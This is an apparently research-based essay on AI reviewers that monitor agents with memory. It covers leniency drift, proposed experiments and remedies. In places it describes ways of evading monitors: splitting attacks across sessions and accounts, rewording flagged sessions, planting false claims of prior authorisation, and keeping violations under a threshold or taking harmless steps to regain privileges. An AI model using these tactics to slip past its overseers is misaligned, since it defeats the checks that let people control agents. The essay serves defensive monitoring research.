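As of November 2026, no published experiment appears to have had one AI reviewer with memory review the same agents over many episodes. Tian and colleagues come closest, but their reviewers started afresh in each session. Temkit used longer histories, but chose the earlier answers in advance instead of letting the reviewer's own decisions accumulate. Yao and colleagues note that the effect of retrieving past cases in a stream of real requests still needs study. It is therefore unknown whether AI reviewers normalize deviance. Existing studies have found some of the necessary parts, but none has shown that they combine into a steady drift.

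Researchers could test this directly by making an agent's requests slightly riskier over several hundred reviews. At intervals, they would give the reviewer a fixed set of test requests that break the policy by known amounts. If the reviewer began to approve test requests it had refused at the start, its standard would have loosened. The researchers would have to keep the test requests and verdicts out of the reviewer's memory, or it could repeat its earlier answers.

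Two comparisons would help explain any change. A reviewer without memory should give the same verdicts throughout, apart from random variation. A second reviewer with memory could receive the agent's requests in random order. If it became as lenient as the first reviewer with memory, the cause would be the content of the history, such as the large number of approvals, rather than the gradual steps.

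## Limiting memory without losing the record

Developers can guard against drift before that experiment is run. The simplest remedy is a stateless reviewer, which can't defend its old verdicts, continue a run of approvals or favour an agent it remembers. But it also can't detect harm that an agent spreads over many steps when each step looks harmless.

### Harm that no single step reveals

Suppose an agent reads a confidential file, summarises it and sends the summary to an outside address. A reviewer that receives only the last request sees an ordinary network call and can't tell where the text came from.

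Attackers already exploit this. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets by dividing the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions. Brown and colleagues built an attack that splits a task across user accounts and tested it against a monitor that reads one context at a time. At modest false-alarm rates, the monitor caught nearly every attack that stayed within one context but only 20% of those spread across accounts.

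A very small memory can help with this. NEXUS (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) is a program that checks an agent's plan before any of it runs. It can allow the plan, block it, send it back for revision or ask the user to confirm it. It mainly uses fixed rules, but a simple statistical risk score helps it choose between blocking a plan and asking the user.

The researchers wrote 120 sessions of several turns each. In 95 of them, a critical turn was unsafe because of what had happened earlier, and the other 25 were legitimate. NEXUS caught all 95 unsafe turns with memory and none without it. With memory, it also raised no false alarms on the 25 legitimate sessions. In one session, NEXUS blocked three deletions and the agent then asked to read a sensitive file. NEXUS allowed this without memory, but with memory it asked the user first.

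The perfect score shows that the mechanism works on the patterns its designers had in mind. They wrote the sessions themselves and haven't yet tested the mechanism on records of real agents. With only 25 legitimate sessions, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 14%.

The memory's contents matter more here than the score. It records the sensitive items the agent has been exposed to, the permissions the agent has accumulated, the number of unsafe attempts, and a running total of costs. It doesn't contain an opinion of the agent or a list of approvals. The researchers connected it only to the rule for asking the user for confirmation, so a long history can make NEXUS more cautious but never more lenient.

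Such a program can't judge an agent's purpose, though. In another test, harmful and harmless tasks often used the same tools, and about half of the tasks NEXUS flagged were harmless. A developer might therefore let a program keep the counts and leave the judgement to a language model.

### How much history to show

Giving a language model the whole history doesn't solve the problem either. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) introduced CSTM-Bench, a set of tests with 26 attacks, each spread over several sessions, and 28 harmless scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked for the attacks by reading each session separately, the full log at once, or a memory of up to 50 entries that a ranking program had selected as the most surprising.

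A second model, Claude Opus 4.7, then reworded the flagged sessions until the first method no longer flagged them or six attempts had failed. It had to keep details such as file names and web addresses, so the evidence linking the sessions remained.

| What the model read | Attacks caught, original wording | Attacks caught, reworded | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 12 of 28 |
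| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 28 |
| Up to 50 selected entries | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 28 |

The rewording was meant to cause the fall from 26 to 14, so the result for the full log is more informative. With the full log, the model caught five of the 12 attacks that the separate readings now missed, but it missed six that they still caught. The longest log filled less than 15% of the model's context window, so lack of space doesn't explain the misses. Azarafrooz attributes them to dilution, in which a few suspicious messages lose their influence among many routine ones. A reviewer that reads a long log of approvals might have the same difficulty.

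A reviewer can also be too suspicious of an ordinary history. Half of the harmless scenarios, 14 in all, resembled attacks. Some contained a long run of routine approvals followed by one more harmless request. Sonnet raised false alarms on nine of the 14 when it read sessions separately, on seven when it had the full log and on three when it had the selected entries.

The selected memory did best overall, but the test doesn't show that its limited size was the reason. The attack scenarios contained 22 to 40 messages each. If each message took one entry, the 50-entry limit never applied, and the gain came from how the program ranked and merged the messages. The model also received a different prompt with this memory. Azarafrooz calls all the figures directional because the scenarios were few and synthetic and every model came from Anthropic.

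Brown and colleagues tried selection on a larger scale. In their system, a standard monitor first scores each request by itself. The system then groups similar requests from different accounts and keeps the suspicious ones from each group. When a group has enough evidence, or a new request looks suspicious on its own, a language model reads the related requests together. The system caught attacks about 30% earlier than standard monitors and added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic, though its advantage shrank as the volume of harmless traffic grew.

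Both of these memories store what looks suspicious, while a verdict log consists mostly of approvals, so they are less likely than the log to teach a reviewer that approval is the usual answer. But a file containing only an agent's most suspicious moments would make an honest agent look bad.

### Facts and outcomes without verdicts

A developer who wants a fuller record could store what happened and leave out what the reviewer decided. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a similar approach called artifact memory, in which an AI judge keeps files and reports from a case and reopens them when a later check needs them. For a coding agent, the record might hold the exact request, the user's own words and the results of later tests, but it would omit the reviewer's approval, risk score and rationale.

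This removes the earlier score that a reviewer might anchor on, the answer it might defend and the run of labels it might continue. Past cases can still influence the reviewer, though. In Yao and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek became stricter when it was shown the facts of sound cases, even without any recorded decisions.

It's also hard to hide a verdict completely. If the record shows that an upload took place, the reviewer can infer that someone approved it. The software could store requests without noting whether they went ahead, but then the reviewer wouldn't know whether the confidential file had already left the company. For serious actions, lacking that information is worse than seeing some past approvals, so the record should include what happened.

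Limiting memory can also remove sound precedents that would help the reviewer. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* describes a 2025 study by Chen and Zhang in which past decisions led to more accurate verdicts than general rules did in most of the communities they examined. A reasonable compromise is to keep a verdict only after something independent of the reviewer has confirmed it. The record should also include the user's consent, stored as a fact about what the user agreed to and which risks they had seen.

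### Hiding the agent's identity

Removing agents' names should make it harder for a reviewer to favour one of them. It doesn't reduce anchoring or majority-label bias, which don't depend on whose work the reviewer is judging. It also has little effect within one long session, where every request comes from the same agent.

A reviewer that isn't told which agent it is checking can't check a repeat offender more closely. A developer can avoid this problem by dividing the work. A program with access to the agents' identities sets how often each one is checked, and the reviewer judges each request without being told whose it is or why the program selected it. An agent's record then affects how often it is checked but not the standard it has to meet. After a confirmed violation, for example, the program might raise the share of an agent's actions that are checked from 5% to 50%.

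Hiding a name may not stop a model from claiming to recognise the work. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), models reviewed papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Of Claude Opus 4.6's 284 reviews of submissions for 2027, 19 stated that it recognised the paper, and 15 of those 19 leaned towards acceptance. All 19 papers first appeared online at least three months after the model's release, so they can't have been in its training data.

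The study also had Opus 4.6 review 39 papers that the conference had already decided on. The model claimed to recognise 11 and accepted all of them, including three that the conference had rejected and one that its authors had withdrawn. The newer Opus 5.5 claimed to recognise the paper in 14 reviews but accepted only five of those papers, the number the study had predicted.

So in one model, even mistaken familiarity was associated with leniency. The familiarity may not have caused the leniency, because a paper that resembles well-known work could seem both familiar and good. The numbers are also small, but they are a reason for developers to test whether anonymous review works with a particular model instead of assuming it does.

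### Resets and rotation

A reset clears the reviewer's history at set times, such as after every twenty reviews or at the end of each task. Codex's reviewer already does something like this when it starts afresh on an unrelated task. In the simple model of drift, a reviewer that compares each request with the last approved one can move one unit further from the rule each time. If the software clears the history after every ten reviews, the reviewer can move up to ten units from the rule before the limit returns to one.

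Frequent resets also make it easier to miss harm spread over several requests. Suppose a harmful pattern consists of *m* requests in a row, starts at a random point and is visible only to a reviewer that remembers all of them. If the software resets the reviewer after every *n* reviews, and *n* is at least *m*, the chance that the whole pattern falls between two resets is

(*n* − *m* + 1)/*n*.

The chance that a pattern of five consecutive requests falls entirely between two resets is 80% if the reset comes every twenty reviews, 60% if it comes every ten and only 20% if it comes every five. Counters like those in NEXUS can survive a reset, so they would preserve some of the information the reviewer loses. No evidence yet supports any particular interval.

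Rotating between two copies of the same model is like asking the same reviewer again if they share a log, because both copies have the same weights and read the same text. With human inspectors, rotation can work even when the newcomer reads the old files, because the newcomer has different habits and no ties to the site.

Rotating copies of an AI reviewer wouldn't end an exchange of favours either, if the reviewer ever had a reason for one, because every copy would find the earlier dealings in the log. The one likely benefit is less pressure to stay consistent with old verdicts if the log presents them as another reviewer's, but a developer could make that change to the log without rotating copies.

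Rotation could achieve more if the new reviewer starts without the old verdicts or runs on a different model. A different model may catch errors that the first one repeatedly misses, although it can still anchor on a shared log. But rotation can also lead to uneven treatment. The two versions of Opus handled supposedly familiar papers so differently that a paper's outcome could have depended on which version reviewed it. An agent might also get a refused request approved by resubmitting it after the next rotation.

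### A second reviewer with no history

A reviewer can keep its full memory, which it needs to spot harm spread over many steps, if a second reviewer with no memory checks a random sample of its approvals. These checks can reveal leniency but don't prevent it. The amount of extra work depends on the size of the sample.

The second reviewer should run on the same model as the first when the goal is to measure the effect of history, even though another copy is a weak check on whether an action was safe. If the two copies differ only in their history, a consistent difference between their verdicts can be attributed to it. Khullar and colleagues' results are encouraging, since GPT-5 was a better judge of its own code in a new conversation.

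A small sample takes time to produce results. Suppose a reviewer approves 700 actions and 1% of those approvals are wrong. A second reviewer checks a random 5% of the approvals and notices 90% of the wrong ones it sees. It has about a 28% chance of finding at least one. After 7,000 approvals, it will have found about three on average, and the chance of finding at least one rises to 96%. A developer who wants to prevent individual disasters should therefore check all of the most dangerous actions and use the random sample to look for a trend.

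When the two reviewers disagree, the second may be the one that is wrong. It may refuse an upload, for example, because it has no record that the user agreed to it an hour earlier. The second reviewer should receive the facts of the case, including any consent, and a person should decide the disagreements that remain. If these disagreements become more common as the first reviewer's history grows, and the person usually sides with the second reviewer, the first is probably becoming more lenient.

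### Fixed reference cases

Another option is to put the same few examples in every prompt, with verdicts that people have checked. One might be a request that the policy only just allows, and another a request that it only just prohibits. The examples would give the reviewer a fixed reference point as the log grows.

The closest evidence shows a small benefit. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, asked models to score four answers to a question from 1 to 10. A model was right if it gave the best answer the highest score. They tried adding an example that the model had already scored, which they call calibration context. The results for GPT-5.4 on about 1,750 questions were:

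| Addition to the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| A good answer with its score | 72.4% |
| A bad answer with its score | 73.8% |
| One sentence on what to look for | 74.7% |

The bad example helped slightly more than the good one, perhaps because it is easier to see how an answer differs from a known failure. An example from a different subject helped as much as one from the same subject. All of these gains are modest compared with the baseline's uncertainty of about two points. When the researchers averaged eight scores for each answer, accuracy rose to 81.5%, and adding the bad example raised it only to 81.7%. The written criterion still helped, raising accuracy to 83.6%.

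This suggests that a developer should improve the written policy before adding examples. But the experiment couldn't show whether reference cases prevent leniency, because if a model gave every answer two extra points, the same answer would usually still win. The researchers also drew a new example at random for each question, and the model scored it in a single reading.

Reference cases take little effort beyond choosing them. The main risk is that the reviewer copies the verdict from whichever example looks most like the new request. Tian and colleagues found that a correct exception could mislead a model in this way, so each example should include the fact that decided it.

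### Entries with an origin and an expiry date

Memory is dangerous partly because entries can lose their context. Ding and colleagues propose six questions to ask about any stored item: what gives it authority, where it applies, whether it can change, where it came from, whether its effects can be undone, and whether it is evidence, a preference or a command. The entry "network access approved" leaves almost all of these questions unanswered. A better entry would record that the user approved one upload to one server at 10:14, for the current task only.

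Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found more research on storing and retrieving such records than on governing them. They propose, among other rules, that an item's scope should never expand as it moves through the system. This would prevent a model from turning permission for one upload into a general note that the user allows uploads.

*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds some of these ideas into the software around an agent. Its memory is append-only, so new entries can't overwrite old ones. Each entry records its author, source type, time and hash, a short code calculated from the text and used to detect later changes. Permissions are separate from the memory. Each one lets the agent use a particular tool and expires after a set time or number of uses.

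Recording where each memory came from would make it easier for an AI reviewer to discount what the agent claims about its own past. CSTM-Bench includes attacks that use a later message to present earlier suspicious activity as an authorised exercise and request that the reviewer withdraw its alarm. A reviewer can't verify such a claim from the message alone, so the software should accept it only through a channel the agent can't write to. SAFEHARNESS isn't strict enough for this, because by default it gives messages from other agents the same trust as messages from the user.

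An expiry date limits how long an old approval can influence new decisions. Some entries should instead expire after an event, such as a change to the policy or to the model behind the agent. But users then have to confirm things again, and if this happens too often, they may stop reading what they confirm.

These records alone don't make a memory trustworthy. A hash shows that nobody has changed an entry, but a false entry can also have a valid hash. Lin and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2 with invented history that claimed prior authorisation. Even with SAFEHARNESS, an agent that learned from its own experience behaved unsafely in about 56% of these tests. Across all test conditions, SAFEHARNESS reduced the same agent's unsafe behaviour from about 62% to 38–39%. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the records of origin contributed.

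SAFEHARNESS also shows how expiry can go wrong. It checks an agent more closely if violations exceed 30% of its last 20 actions, so an agent that commits five violations in every 20 actions (25%) would never trigger the closer checks. After the system restricts an agent for an unsafe action, a run of safe actions, such as five in a row, restores some of its privileges and relaxes the checks. An agent could therefore get lighter checks by taking a few harmless steps. Confirmed serious violations should stay on record much longer than routine approvals.

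### A test for leniency drift

The test proposed for normalization of deviance can be extended to show what kind of history makes a reviewer lenient. The same reviewer would judge the same series of actions under three conditions:

1. **No history.** The reviewer starts each review with only the policy, the request and the facts it needs.
2. **True history.** It also sees its earlier verdicts on this agent, in order.
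3. **Shuffled history.** It sees the same entries in random order, and the log credits them to a different agent.

The researchers periodically insert an action that they know breaks the policy. The miss rate is the share of these violations that the reviewer approves. Each violation has to be clear from the request, the policy and the facts available in every condition. Otherwise the reviewer without a history would miss some violations for lack of information, which is a real drawback of statelessness but a different problem from leniency.

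Let *m*ₕ(*t*) be the miss rate at episode *t* under history condition *h*. The researchers fit a straight line to it,

*m*ₕ(*t*) ≈ *a*ₕ + *b*ₕ*t*,

where *b*ₕ is the average change in the miss rate per episode. If *b*₀ is the same slope for the stateless reviewer, then

leniency drift = *b*ₕ − *b*₀.

Suppose the miss rate rises from 10% to 22% over 400 episodes when the reviewer has the true history, and from 10% to 14% when it has no history. The slopes are three percentage points and one percentage point per 100 episodes, so the leniency drift is the difference, two points per 100 episodes. The increase without history can't come from memory. The later violations were probably harder to spot, and subtracting the no-history slope removes that part of the increase.

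The researchers should compare the heights of the lines as well as their slopes. A history might raise the miss rate as soon as it appears and have little further effect, much as a single exception did in Tian and colleagues' tests. The slope would then be close to zero.

If the drift is the same with the true and the shuffled history, neither the agent's identity nor the order of events is needed to explain it. If the drift appears only with the true history, either could be responsible, because the shuffled condition changes both the name and the order. A fourth condition, with the true order but another agent's name, would separate the two effects. Less drift under the other name would suggest favouritism, while drift that decreased only when the events were shuffled would suggest gradual acceptance.

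The miss rate should be reported with the share of harmless actions that the reviewer refuses. If misses rise while wrongful refusals fall, the reviewer has become more lenient. If both rise, it has become worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, and a stricter threshold wouldn't fix that.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) is a precedent for part of this design. It gave agents the same request with and without memory and compared the safety of their responses. A language model judged which responses were unsafe, but when a person checked 855 pairs of responses, only 50% to 69% of the model's positive findings were correct, depending on what it was judging. Planted violations are useful here because researchers know the right answer in advance.

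Other details could spoil the comparison. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* cites work by Zhou and colleagues in which changing only the text around the same content could reverse a safety verdict. Some trials should therefore replace the history with irrelevant text of the same length. The researchers also need to use the same version of the model throughout, since an update could look like drift. They can keep the violations out of the reviewer's memory by testing each one in a temporary copy of the session.

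The researchers would need about 200 violations in each quarter to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20% between the first and last quarters of a run. With one violation in every ten episodes, a 400-episode run provides only ten per quarter, so they would need at least 20 runs. They would need more if early decisions caused some runs to diverge, as happened in Liu and colleagues' repeated games.

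The same setup could compare the remedies. The researchers would replace the true history with a record of only the facts, add fixed reference cases, or reset the reviewer every twenty episodes, and then measure the drift again. A separate set of violations, each spread over several requests, would show how much each remedy weakens the reviewer's ability to connect the requests.
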